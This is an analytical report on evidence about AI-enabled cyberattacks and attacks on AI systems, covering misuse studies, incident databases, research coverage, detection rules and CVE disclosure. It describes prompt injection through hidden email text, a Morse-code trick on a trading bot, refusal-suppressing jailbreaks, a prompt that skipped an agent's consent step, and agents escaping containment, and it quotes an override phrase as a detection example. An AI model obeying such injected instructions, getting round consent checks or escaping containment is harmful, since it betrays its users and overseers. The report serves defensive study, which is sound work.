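The score doesn't measure damage or predict whether an attack will succeed, so an account can score as medium risk without having hurt anyone. The rise from 33% to 56% therefore means that the accounts Anthropic studied became more worrying by its own measure. It doesn't show that harm rose by 70%.

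### Can the rise from 33% to 56% be trusted?

The accounts are not a random sample of attackers, because they exclude anyone who used another company's model or a downloadable one, anyone who disguised their requests well enough to avoid a ban, and banned accounts with too little detail to map. The last exclusion could matter a lot, since long sessions with an agent leave much more to map than a few chat messages. That may be part of why 80% of the accounts in the study had used Claude Code. Guru and colleagues don't say how many accounts Anthropic banned in total, so the study doesn't show what proportion of misuse the 832 represent.

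Detection also changed during the year. If Anthropic got better at spotting people who were working inside victims' networks, the share of high-scoring accounts would rise even if attackers behaved as before. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed but don't estimate how much.

Anthropic also designed the score, and some of its inputs come from the company's own safety classifiers, which are programs that flag suspicious requests. Guru and colleagues checked for one kind of circularity by removing technical skill from the score, and the ranking of all 832 accounts hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.96). But they also report that accounts that used AI for lateral movement scored well above average (56.4 against 46.8), and that lateral movement has one of the highest risk weights in their scoring. The weighting probably explains some of that difference.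 It would help to see the same check with the technique weights removed.

The most puzzling finding is that little else changed. The most common techniques stayed much the same all year, and the median account used 16 techniques in both halves. Shifts of 6 to 12% in a few techniques seem too small to explain a 1.7-fold rise in the share of risky accounts. The score may reflect something that the technique counts don't, such as how much of the work users handed over to the model, which is roughly what Guru and colleagues believe. Many accounts may already have been close to the line between low and medium risk, so that a small general increase pushed them over it. Or Anthropic's detection may have improved. The company could narrow down these explanations by rescoring the early accounts with its latest classifiers.

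The study is strong evidence of what attackers ask an AI model to do, because the requests are recorded. It is weaker evidence of a trend and cannot show what share of all attacks involve AI.

### What victims and governments reported in late 2026

The defenders' evidence grew quickly in the autumn of 2026, after attackers adopted ARTEX and similar programs. These programs don't include an AI model, so the user connects one. The user then types in a goal, and the program divides the work among agents.

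CISA's 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), reports "numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson refused to say how many federal agencies were affected. Canadian officials described intruders who gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing the target.

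The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had published similar advice six days earlier. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says the NCSC had recorded several incidents since September in which attackers used these programs to break into organisations or disrupt their work. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* explains that the weaknesses were ordinary, such as default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems. Most had probably existed for years without anyone trying to exploit them.

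Both agencies are credible on the main point because they deal with victims directly and have no AI model to sell. But neither published case details that an outsider could check, and "numerous" and "several" are too vague to compare with each other or with last year. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The NCSC sorts these attacks by seriousness, not by whether the attacker used AI, and the year covered ended just before the rise began.

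In the autumn, incident response companies told Reuters that they had seen 30 to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. That increase fits a surge in automated attacks but doesn't show how many of the breaches involved AI. The company Infrawatch counted 10,848 services running programs of this kind on 8,105 computers. These are installations, some of which presumably belong to legitimate testers.

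Reports of the same incident can give very different figures. In October, attackers used ARTEX in a campaign that reached customers of ConnectWise, a company whose backup product many businesses use. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, which summarises an FBI notice of 13 November, says the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, which covers the same notice, says the attackers attempted to sign in to that many. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* attributes the count of attempts to Microsoft and reports that the security company Huntress found at least 162 customers that the attackers had actually compromised. Counting every attempt as a compromise could therefore overstate the number of victims by a factor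 of about 14.

Attempted attacks matter too, especially for measuring how much attackers can now take on at once. They are closer to what an AI company counts, since its request logs mostly record attempts. Definitions of an "incident" also vary. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, from Tenable, another security company, lists seven confirmed incidents between November 2025 and August 2026, and it counts AI systems that escaped their containment as well as those that someone deployed to attack. Anthropic banned more than 700 accounts in an overlapping period. These numbers don't conflict, because a banned account is not a confirmed attack, but they could easily be misused to argue that the threat is large or small.

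Perhaps the strongest evidence that criminals rely on these programs comes from South Korea. According to iAfrica, police there arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations and the theft of about 8.2 million records, carried out mostly with ARTEX. A police investigation can connect a tool to a person and a list of victims, which neither an AI company nor a victim can normally do alone.

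CISA said that these programs do not change attackers' techniques, whereas Anthropic said that the catalogue of techniques is missing the most important new behaviour. Both can be right, because a victim's logs record the familiar steps of a break-in but not whether a person or a model chose each step.

### Why many security professionals distrust AI companies' reports

Network defenders have had mixed reactions to AI companies' reports. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, from Forrester, a firm that sells research and advice to businesses, describes a split between people who see the reports as a chance to learn and people who dismiss them as marketing.

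Forrester agrees that the reports are partly marketing. In a typical report, the company tells customers that it detected the misuse, stopped it and has since improved its safeguards, which reassures potential buyers. A less flattering interpretation is that a story about a model powerful enough to run a spying campaign advertises the model.

Forrester nevertheless thinks the cynics are making a mistake, because only the AI companies can see this activity and a security team that ignores them loses that information. Forrester also finds the complaints somewhat hypocritical. Security companies have spent years asking everyone to share information while revealing their own breaches only when forced to, and they now expect AI companies to write threat reports to the standard of Microsoft or Google. Forrester has an interest here as well, since it suggests that security leaders use the reports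 to argue for bigger budgets and invites clients to book a session to discuss them.

The sceptics have a good reason for doubt that has little to do with motives. Network defenders are used to evidence they can check and act on. If a report includes the fingerprint of a malicious file, a defender can search for it that afternoon, and a match confirms the report. Defenders can't do that with a percentage of accounts or a risk score. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic regularly shares technical indicators with partners in government and industry, but this doesn't help the many defenders who are not partners.

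The events of late 2026 have settled that attackers are using agents to carry out intrusions. Anthropic had already reported this, and government agencies with their own access to victims now say so too. The sceptics were right that the methods are mostly old. Forrester had reached the same conclusion from the AI companies' own reports, which mostly describe criminals using AI to do familiar things faster.

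Anthropic's expectation about scaffolding has held up less well. In June, Guru and colleagues treated it as something dangerous attackers would build for themselves. A month later, ARTEX made a version of it freely available. If anyone can download scaffolding, having it will soon stop distinguishing skilled groups from beginners.

### Why this visibility may shrink

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that defenders may soon know less about how attackers use AI, even as they see more attacks. Attackers have several reasons to leave the AI services whose owners publish threat reports. Downloadable models may become good enough, or cheap enough, for most purposes. Safeguards may make commercial models too frustrating to use, in which case a company that blocks misuse well can no longer observe the people it has blocked. Many attacks also don't require the best model,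 particularly when attackers can get in with a default password.

When the FBI examined copies of ARTEX under attackers' control, it found that Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. The FBI attributed this to their price, their abilities and the lack of noticeable restrictions when a user describes the work as security testing. The NCSC also found attackers using cheap open models or buying access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. Most attackers who use open models won't appear in the logs that Anthropic and OpenAI keep, and those who buy resold access may appear under an innocent customer's stolen account.

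The market in stolen accounts suggests that criminals still want the commercial models. Help Net Security reports that some victims of this kind of theft were billed more than $100,000 for a single day. As long as the best commercial models are clearly better than the free ones, some attackers will keep using them, and some of those attackers will get caught.

The evidence from victims could also get worse. Responders can recognise the current programs partly because they generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, and Google's analysts expect them to become stealthier as the models improve. An agent that drew little attention and erased its traces would leave what looks like an ordinary break-in. The essay's suggestions include better forensic methods for telling whether AI was involved, and more decoys like Amazon's, which don't depend on an AI company's logs or a victim's willingness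 to talk.

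## What is known about attacks on AI systems, and who holds the evidence?

Most of the evidence on AI-enabled attacks comes from victims' networks and AI companies' logs. Few public records of either kind exist for attacks on AI systems, so outsiders learn about them mainly from laboratory papers, reports of software flaws and news stories. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts from universities and industry, describes a large academic literature on such attacks but relatively few documented incidents in working systems.

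In the mail-assistant example, an AI security researcher could publish the attack's success rate even if the attack had no victims. Someone who found the flaw could report it to the vendor, and it might get a CVE identifier even if nobody had exploited it. A flaw in the programming assistant GitHub Copilot got one in 2025. A journalist would write about the eleven stolen contracts only if somebody at the manufacturer talked. The vendor may well have the best evidence, a log containing the white text, but would have little reason to search for it unless the manufacturer complained.

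### How the main databases compare

In June 2025, Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections of AI incidents and flaws. The table below shows their comparison, along with three newer counts. "Reproducible" means that someone else could repeat the attack from the information in the entry.

| Collection | Entries | Main sources | Reproducible | Linked to CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | about 19,565 (December 2026), up from over 4,500 | News | No | No |
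| AIRD | over 2,000 (June 2025) | Submissions | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 1,618 (July 2026), up from over 1,000 | News, research papers | No | No |
| huntr | over 1,500 (June 2025) | Submissions | Yes | Yes |
| Deepfake DB | 200 (June 2025) | News | No | No |
| AVID | 53 (June 2025) | News, research papers | No | Indirectly |
| MITRE case studies | 57, up from 31 | News, research papers | No | Yes |
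| LVE | 36 (June 2025) | News, research papers, submissions | Yes | No |
| Grosse and colleagues | 32 (June 2025) | Anonymous reports | No | No |

The largest collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, contains very little about attacks on AI systems. It counts "hazards" (events that could plausibly lead to harm) as well as incidents. Its 18 newest entries in early December 2026 included Elon Musk's warnings about human extinction and a speech in which the Greek prime minister told students about deepfakes. At least seven of the 18 concerned AI-enabled attacks or warnings about them, and none described an attack on an AI system.

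The OECD uses software to find entries for its AI incident monitor in a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The number of entries has roughly quadrupled since June 2025, but the OECD says incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The increase therefore probably reflects growth in news coverage of AI more than growth in the danger it poses.

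The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, another database of AI harms and controversies, also rely on news reports, according to *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026). Adding the three totals together would count many events more than once and miss any that never reached a journalist.

People choose the entries in the AI Incident Database, which makes them more relevant but introduces a different bias. The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, of which 11 went into a group covering agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Atherton (2026) warns in *AI Incident Roundup* against treating the sizes of such groups as frequencies. The same batch contains a cluster of incidents from Kosovo because Atherton noticed manipulated election videos there and then searched back through the local press.

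News datasets can still give a rough idea of proportions. *RiskNet* (2026) sorts news reports of AI incidents by type of risk and puts 9.09% under security vulnerabilities of AI systems and attacks on them. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm account for 18.16%, and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation for 11.75%. Journalists evidently report on AI as a weapon much more often than on AI as a target. A newspaper can easily explain a fraud that uses a cloned voice, and the victim usually knows that it happened.

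Network defenders would find AIRD and huntr the easiest to use, because others can reproduce the entries and look up the matching CVE records. But both are collections of flaws, with few or no victims. Bieringer and colleagues class huntr's entries as ordinary security problems, such as a bug in a machine-learning toolkit that lets an outsider run programs on the server. They class AIRD's 2,000 entries as AI security, but say few of them are incidents.

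The case studies in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of techniques against AI systems, are the closest thing to the incident reports behind ATT&CK. ATLAS now also labels each technique by maturity. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase added more than 20 case studies. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, puts the total at 57, which is still small, and some of the case studies describe the work of researchers rather than criminals.

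Grosse and colleagues' collection of 32 incidents is the only one in the table drawn from anonymous reports by people who work with AI systems. It is also one of the smallest, and probably the closest to victims' own records.

### Expert opinion against the incident record

If the public records reflect real attacks, they should roughly agree with what practitioners see. Lambros and Wilson (2026) tested this in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. Both help lead work on the OWASP Top 10, a list of the ten most important risks in software built on language models, published by the non-profit security community OWASP.

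Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 records from three databases of software vulnerabilities and from AIAAIC. Three language models sorted the records into 20 types of risk, and a statistical model corrected the counts for sorting errors that human checkers had found. They then compared the resulting ranking of risks with a vote by about 29 practitioners.

The two rankings barely agreed. Cohen's kappa, a measure that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.20, with a 90% interval from -0.16 to 0.57. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it ranked twelfth in the records, with a plausible range from fourth to eighteenth. Persistent memory poisoning, planting false information in what an agent remembers between tasks, ranked fourth among practitioners and sixteenth in the records.

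Lambros and Wilson suggest that memory poisoning is too new to have left many records, and that defences now stop most prompt injections, so few successful ones become public. The second explanation may be partly right, but the source of the records offers a simpler one. About 95% of the records they could sort came from the vulnerability databases, which list flaws in particular products. Prompt injection is a general weakness of language models, and it gets an entry only when someone reports it in a named product. The victim and the manufacturer may never find out about a successful injection. Prompt injection's twelfth place therefore reflects how often people file records about it, and is weak evidence of how often attackers use it.

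The models' sorting was also unreliable for some risks. Of the records they assigned to prompt injection, 93% belonged there, compared with only 13% of those they assigned to attacks on the databases from which language models retrieve documents. OWASP's 2026 list gives the vote three-quarters of the weight and the records one quarter, which seems sensible given the quality of the records.

### What 932 research papers cover

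There is much more academic evidence, but researchers have concentrated on a few kinds of attack. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), by Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues at Palo Alto Networks, analyses 932 papers on attacking language models published between early 2023 and the first half of 2026.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read each paper and listed the attacks mentioned in it. Iyer and colleagues limited the list to attacks on a finished model, which leaves out poisoning during training. Merging different names for the same attack reduced 6,366 mentions to 2,521 distinct attacks. They then placed the types of attack in a grid. Its four rows are the attacker's aims: getting past the model's safety training, hijacking the system and its tools, stealing information, and disrupting the service. Its six columns are the defences the attacker gets around. For example, someone who disguises a forbidden request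 in code gets around the input filter.

Human reviewers agreed with 92% of a sample of 200 classifications. In another check, the model found 76 of the 85 attacks that the papers mentioned, and most of the ones it missed were obscure.

Jailbreaks appeared in 712 of the papers, prompt injection in 192, information disclosure in 55 and service disruption in 49. As agents became more common between late 2023 and the first half of 2026, attacks on safety training fell from 92% to 74% of the distinct attacks, while attempts to hijack a system and its tools rose from 5% to 16%.

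Service disruption deserves more attention than it gets, because language model providers charge by the amount of text processed. Iyer and colleagues cite an attack that made a model use 46 times as much text as normal. If a shop's chatbot normally costs one cent per question, this attack would raise the cost of 10,000 questions from $100 to $4,600. The attacker wouldn't have to steal anything or get the chatbot to say anything forbidden.

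Researchers have also neglected attacks that interfere with a model's internal workings. One such method makes the model less likely to choose the words it would use to refuse. It succeeded on 96% of a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 69% for GCG, the best-known automated jailbreak method. Such attacks usually require direct access to the model, so they mainly concern models that anyone can download.

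Neither kind of attack appears in any of the six public benchmarks that Iyer and colleagues checked. The three main ones, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, together cover at most 6 of the grid's 24 cells. HarmBench covers four of these, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo both cover the other two. Those two concern indirect prompt injection, so the mail-assistant attack would be among the best tested.

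Coverage is better than 6 out of 24 cells suggests, because the cells differ a lot in size and the 6 covered ones contain about 80% of the attack types in the researchers' list. But that list reflects what researchers have chosen to study, so the share of the actual danger covered could be different.

The sample is the study's main weakness. It comes from a database whose owner, Promptfoo, doesn't publish its criteria for including papers. Iyer and colleagues checked the database against an independent survey and found only 8 of the survey's 26 relevant papers in it. They argue that if the database over-represents popular topics, the neglected ones must be even more neglected than they appear. This seems backwards, because if Promptfoo collected too many jailbreak papers, the missing papers would more often be about other subjects, which would be less neglected than the counts suggest. The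 finding about benchmarks does not have this problem, because the researchers read each benchmark's documentation.

Researchers found that the 376 papers mentioning GCG, an attack on language models, used 29 different names for it. Similar confusion led network defenders to create CVE, a shared list of known software vulnerabilities.

### Indicators of compromise for AI systems

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving AI systems the kind of threat intelligence that network defenders already use. The paper, from a research arm of the telecoms company Orange, reviews existing work and does not build or test a system. Indicators of compromise are much better developed for models than for datasets or prompts.

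- **Models.** The security company ReversingLabs found malicious files on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce the fingerprints of four of these files, along with a network address linked to them. A defender can search for these in the same way as for any other malicious program.
- **Datasets.** Here the indicators are mostly suggestions, such as unusual patterns in the data or altered training scripts. A defender has nothing comparable to the list of malicious model files.
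- **Prompts.** Researchers have published collections of attack prompts, which developers can use to test or train a detector. Their quality varies a lot. The largest, HackAPrompt, has 602,000 prompts, many from people competing to fool a model, but no labels. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, advises against using it.

Even the model indicators can be poor. Another security company, NSFOCUS, examined nine malicious models from one Hugging Face user and listed four associated network addresses. Two had no recorded attacks, and the last recorded attack from a third was in December 2019, so that address may well belong to someone else by now.

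Exact fingerprints also stop working as soon as someone edits the file. An attacker could train a malicious model for a few more minutes and upload it again. Krawczyk and colleagues therefore recommend similarity matching, which works in three steps:

1. Software extracts features from the model or dataset, such as a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or a numerical summary of a dataset's contents.
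2. It converts the features into a short string of ones and zeros, using a method that gives similar items similar strings.
3. It counts the positions in which the new string differs from each string in a database of known threats. A low count, called the Hamming distance, suggests a near match.

For example, 10110100 and 10110110 differ in one position out of eight, so the two items are probably related. 10110100 and 01001011 differ in all eight.

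Malware analysts already use similar methods to find modified versions of known programs. It is unclear whether these methods would work as well on models, because developers often build on the same free models. Bieringer and colleagues mention medical applications built on Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models. A poisoned copy of Llama and a harmless medical one would both resemble the original, so they might also resemble each other, and a near match could mean only that two models were built from the same one.

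Krawczyk and colleagues also found large gaps in the existing resources. No standard for classifying AI weaknesses is as widely accepted as CVE is for software. Records in the AI Incident Database usually contain only basic details, such as the date, the system and who was harmed, and volunteers often leave the more technical fields empty. AVID, a non-profit database of AI vulnerabilities, listed 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports, and did not cover systems already in use.

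AVID has since rebuilt its database. It now focuses on reports, which range from an "issue", based on a handful of examples, to a "detection", in which a measurement crosses a set threshold. AVID has not yet published new vulnerability records, partly because people still disagree about what an AI vulnerability is. AVID says it plans a release every one or two weeks, so its counts may soon be out of date.

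### Why detection rules work on some attacks and miss others

Network defenders might start catching malicious prompts by writing detection rules, as they have done for malware for decades. Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* describes a free collection of more than 400 rules for AI agents. Each rule specifies a pattern of text, where to look for it (such as the model's input or the commands it sends to a tool), and test cases to check that it works. The project publishes the rules' recall, the share of attacks in a test set that they catch.

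| Test set | Recall |
|---|---|
| garak, jailbreaks collected "in the wild" | 98.0% |
| HackAPrompt | 66.0% |
| garak, all types of test | 38.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 5.0% |
| HarmBench | 2.5% |
| AdvBench | 1.3% |
| PromptBench | 0.0% |
| PromptInject | 0.0% |

Every rule passed its own tests, according to the project's maintainer, Adam Lin. But the rules match wording and structure, while the model responds to meaning. A rule that looks for "ignore your previous instructions" would miss "the guidance you received earlier is out of date, so please use this instead". A malicious file has the same fingerprint on every computer, but an attacker can phrase a malicious instruction in many ways and ask a chatbot for more.

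The low figures on AdvBench are less alarming than they look, because AdvBench consists largely of plain requests for harmful content, which contain no attack patterns for the rules to detect. PromptInject does contain attempts to override a model's instructions, which the rules are supposed to catch, so the low figures there are harder to excuse.

The rules address all ten risks on OWASP's list for agents and 78 of the 85 techniques in the SAFE-MCP catalogue. A buyer who saw only those figures would expect much better detection than the test results suggest. Recall also doesn't measure how often the rules flag harmless text, which a security team would need to know before letting the rules block anything.

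The rules are still useful for catching attackers who copy a known prompt from the internet, as many presumably do. Microsoft and Cisco both use them, and MISP, a platform defenders use to exchange threat intelligence, has added related material. The project recommends combining the rules with other protections, such as running agents in isolation and having a person approve risky actions.

### How often do these attacks succeed outside the laboratory?

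Some attacks on AI systems have succeeded, but nobody can calculate a success rate from the public databases, because that requires the number of attempts and the databases mostly contain attacks that somebody noticed. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a study that found only 89 real-world attack scenarios in ATLAS and the AI Incident Database combined.

Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 includes at least three cases:

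- Someone reportedly sent a Morse code message that got a trading bot linked to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to transfer $200,000 in cryptocurrency tokens.
- Meta's AI support assistant reportedly enabled attackers to take over well-known Instagram accounts.
- A petition to a Brazilian labour court reportedly contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate Galileu, an AI system. The database records this one as an attempt.

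These cases are probably the easiest to notice, because cryptocurrency transfers are usually public and the owner of a famous Instagram account soon realises that someone else is using it. A case in which an assistant quietly forwards contracts is much less likely to be recorded in a database.

Pustozerova and colleagues repeat the point that attackers prefer easy methods to sophisticated ones, but the studies they cite date from 2023 and 2024, before companies gave agents access to so many mailboxes and accounts. They may still be right about sophisticated attacks, but an attack can be as simple as a message in Morse code.

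Laboratory success rates don't show how many attacks succeed in practice. Suppose a hidden instruction works on a certain mail assistant 2% of the time. If a criminal sends it to 50,000 people and one in ten uses that assistant, it will succeed about 100 times. If no criminal sends it, it will never succeed, even though the laboratory rate is still 2%. The real number also depends on what each assistant has permission to do and whether anything else blocks the message.

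The companies that run AI assistants are in the best position to measure how often attackers target the assistants with hidden instructions and how often the attacks succeed. They could search their logs for hidden instructions in incoming mail and web pages, then count how many their assistants followed, though this would miss the best-disguised attacks.

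## Does AI need vulnerability and incident reporting of its own?

A researcher who finds that a mail assistant follows instructions in hidden text should tell someone who can fix the assistant and warn its other users. Network defenders have a well-established process for doing this with ordinary software. People disagree about whether the same process can handle flaws in AI systems or whether a new one is needed.

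### How a software flaw gets reported and fixed

Take the payroll program mentioned earlier, whose web form passes whatever a visitor types straight to a database.

1. A researcher types a database command into the form, gets back other people's salaries, and writes down the steps so that someone else can repeat them.
2. The researcher tells the company that makes the program, and both sides keep the flaw secret until a fix is ready. Security people call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and a standard handbook for it is CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, also acts as a go-between when a flaw affects several companies.
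3. A CVE numbering authority, an organisation that the CVE Program allows to issue numbers, gives the flaw a number. The authority is often the company itself.
4. Someone rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which takes account of how hard the flaw is to exploit and what an attacker would gain. The record also names the type of weakness, from a MITRE list called CWE.
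5. The company releases a corrected version and publishes a record of which versions have the flaw. Customers' scanning software compares that record with the versions they have installed, and the customers update.

Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the company that makes a product normally gets the first chance to assign a CVE ID to a flaw in it. If the flaw is already public and the company refuses, or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root has to decide whether the vulnerability is real. If it is, the Root has up to 72 hours to get another authority to assign the ID.

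### Where an AI flaw stops fitting

Now suppose the researcher instead reports the mail assistant and attaches the email with the white text. Language models can respond differently each time. If the trick works 2% of the time, an engineer who tries it 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing it work, and would need about 149 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A busy team could easily close the report long before trying that many times.

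An engineer who does see the attack work can't fix the assistant by correcting a few readable lines of code, as with the payroll program, because the mistake is somewhere in the numbers the assistant's model learned in training. It is also unclear who should fix it. One company trained the model, another built the assistant around it, and the manufacturer let the assistant send mail without asking, so each could reasonably blame one of the others.

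Other assistants probably have the same weakness. The CVE Program gives products one number if they share the faulty code and separate numbers otherwise. This works well for a software library copied into many programs. But assistants that run on different companies' models may all obey white text for much the same reason, and each would need its own number. When two assistants run on modified copies of one model, it is hard to say whether they share "code".

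Coordinated disclosure also assumes that a fix will eventually arrive. A major topic at the workshop behind *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) was whether it can work for flaws that nobody can patch. Without a fix, the researcher can stay silent indefinitely, leaving users unaware, or publish a working attack that nobody can stop. If the model is private, outsiders may not be able to check the report.

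### The argument for a separate system

In *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer and colleagues conclude from differences like these that adapting the existing processes to AI security is "doomed to fail". They propose an independent third party instead.

Perhaps the best reason for a third party is that a product's maker has so much influence over whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability. This matters little for the payroll program, because anyone can buy a copy and check, but hardly anyone can check a private model, and its owner has reasons to say that a flaw doesn't count. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, several workshop participants thought that AI flaws attract more attention than ordinary ones, so companies may prefer not to look for them.

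*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors, found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Companies that make models were the most likely to mention them, while many that build applications, such as mail assistants, had generic policies that didn't cover AI security. Government advice on setting up a reporting channel is easy to find, including a new guide that CISA and agencies from several countries published in July 2026, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*.

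Much the same group has also designed a reporting form. For *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024, revised 2026), Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues asked twelve experts what they would want from one. The form keeps vulnerabilities and incidents in separate, linked records, because one flaw can cause many incidents and one incident can involve several flaws. The vulnerability record describes the model, its intended use, and where its data, weights and code came from. The incident record covers the attacker's access and intent, the defences in place, and the harm.

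Three of the authors filled in the form for the same five incidents. They compared their answers using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two people share by the number of different labels they used between them. For example, if two people each choose four labels and three match, the index is 3/5, or 0.6. The authors' average agreement with one another was 0.71, and ChatGPT's agreement with people was about 0.55. The test was small, and it favored agreement because the people filling in the form had designed it.

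The form doesn't yet cover AI agents or AI-enabled attacks, so it would exclude the mail-assistant case, which involves both. Bieringer and colleagues are working on a version for agents. Some early readers also found the form bureaucratic.

The design is much closer to CVE than "doomed to fail" would suggest. It has similar identifiers and would need a governing body like CVE's numbering authorities, and Bieringer and colleagues raise the possibility of eventually integrating the two. Both sides want numbered records and disagree mostly about what a record should contain and who should decide what goes in.

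### The argument for extending CVE

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) makes the practical case for extension. Defenders already use CVE, so adding AI flaws to it would be the fastest way to get people to accept and use the new records. With a separate list, the manufacturer's security team would have to know that it existed and remember to check it. (One of the authors of *Mind the Gap* works at Palo Alto Networks, so the company has people on both sides.)

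The CVE Program's rules are also less restrictive than critics imply. Under the 2024 version, a numbering authority must not refuse to number a flaw solely because it involves AI, and it should assign a number whether or not a fix exists.

Network defenders have also lived with flaws they cannot fix. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, the insecure system that networks use to share routes for internet traffic. Engineers block known attacks, make new ones harder, and add other layers of protection.

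Sinha and colleagues suggest recording an unpatchable AI flaw as a type of weakness, as in CWE, and each particular case as a vulnerability, as in CVE. MITRE already has a CWE entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, so a hundred vulnerable assistants could each have a CVE number that points to it. The entry grew out of a June 2024 submission by Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian and material from two earlier contributors, according to *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a listing run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

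NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE should cover the software around a model but almost never the model itself. It applies two tests, whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether a CVE number would help users fix that particular model. NVIDIA thinks models almost never meet either test, because any model with unrestricted access is open to the same attacks. A CVE record of that shared weakness would give a security team nothing to act on.

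NVIDIA compares attacks on models to the payroll flaw. When an attacker types commands into a web form, the database works as designed, and the fault is in the application that passed the commands along. The comparison is good but incomplete. A programmer can stop the payroll attack completely by sending the visitor's text to the database separately from the commands, but nobody has a reliable equivalent for language models, which take in instructions and data through the same channel. The developer can limit the damage, for instance by making the assistant ask before it sends attachments to a new address, but can't remove the cause.

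### Which AI flaws have received numbers

As of September 2022, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* had identified only one CVE entry for a vulnerability in a machine-learning model. The flaw let an attacker copy the model that Proofpoint's email product used to filter spam, and use the copy to work out how to get messages past the original. It might not qualify for a CVE entry today, because CVE numbering authorities have had instructions since August 2024 not to count getting past a detector as a vulnerability, except in cases such as a product failing to catch a specific pattern it claims to catch.

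CVE numbers for flaws in software built around language models are now fairly common. CVE-2024-3303 covers a prompt injection that could expose private issues in GitLab, a service where programmers store code and track bugs. An outside researcher reported it through a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. The record lists the affected versions from 16.0 onwards and the three releases that fixed them, according to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*.

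CVE-2026-78379, a record from August 2026, is a clear example of what gets fixed. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools for AI agents, asks a person for consent before running certain code. A crafted prompt could get the agent to pass along a setting that skipped this step, letting the attacker run any program on the agent's computer. Version 0.8.5 fixes the flaw, according to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. The fix restores the consent step but presumably leaves the model as easy to mislead as before.

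Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* lists several such flaws in Claude Code, each with the version that fixes it. It also reports that scanning technology detected only 44% of the Claude flaws on its list. A CVE number lets defenders find a flaw on their systems, but someone still has to add a check for it to the scanners.

Other flaws can't easily get numbers. OpenAI is a numbering authority for its own products, and its November 2025 policy excludes jailbreaks and other problems with a model's output (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI also generally won't number flaws on its own servers, probably because it can fix those without customers installing anything. If OpenAI refuses, a researcher who has published the flaw can ask a Root to decide, but the Root would still have to agree that the flaw is a vulnerability.

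A working group that the CVE Program set up in August 2024 has been trying to define more clearly which AI flaws should get a CVE number. According to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*, one of the group's early conclusions was that a prompt injection that only gets past a filter should generally not get a number, while an injection that exposes personal data or has another conventional security effect can. By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook and told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in the applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's position.

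By that test, the mail-assistant flaw should qualify because it leaks contracts. But the vendor could describe the same email as a way around its prompt filter, which wouldn't qualify, or follow OpenAI's practice and leave out flaws on its own servers. Whether the flaw got a number would then depend largely on who described it and where the software ran.

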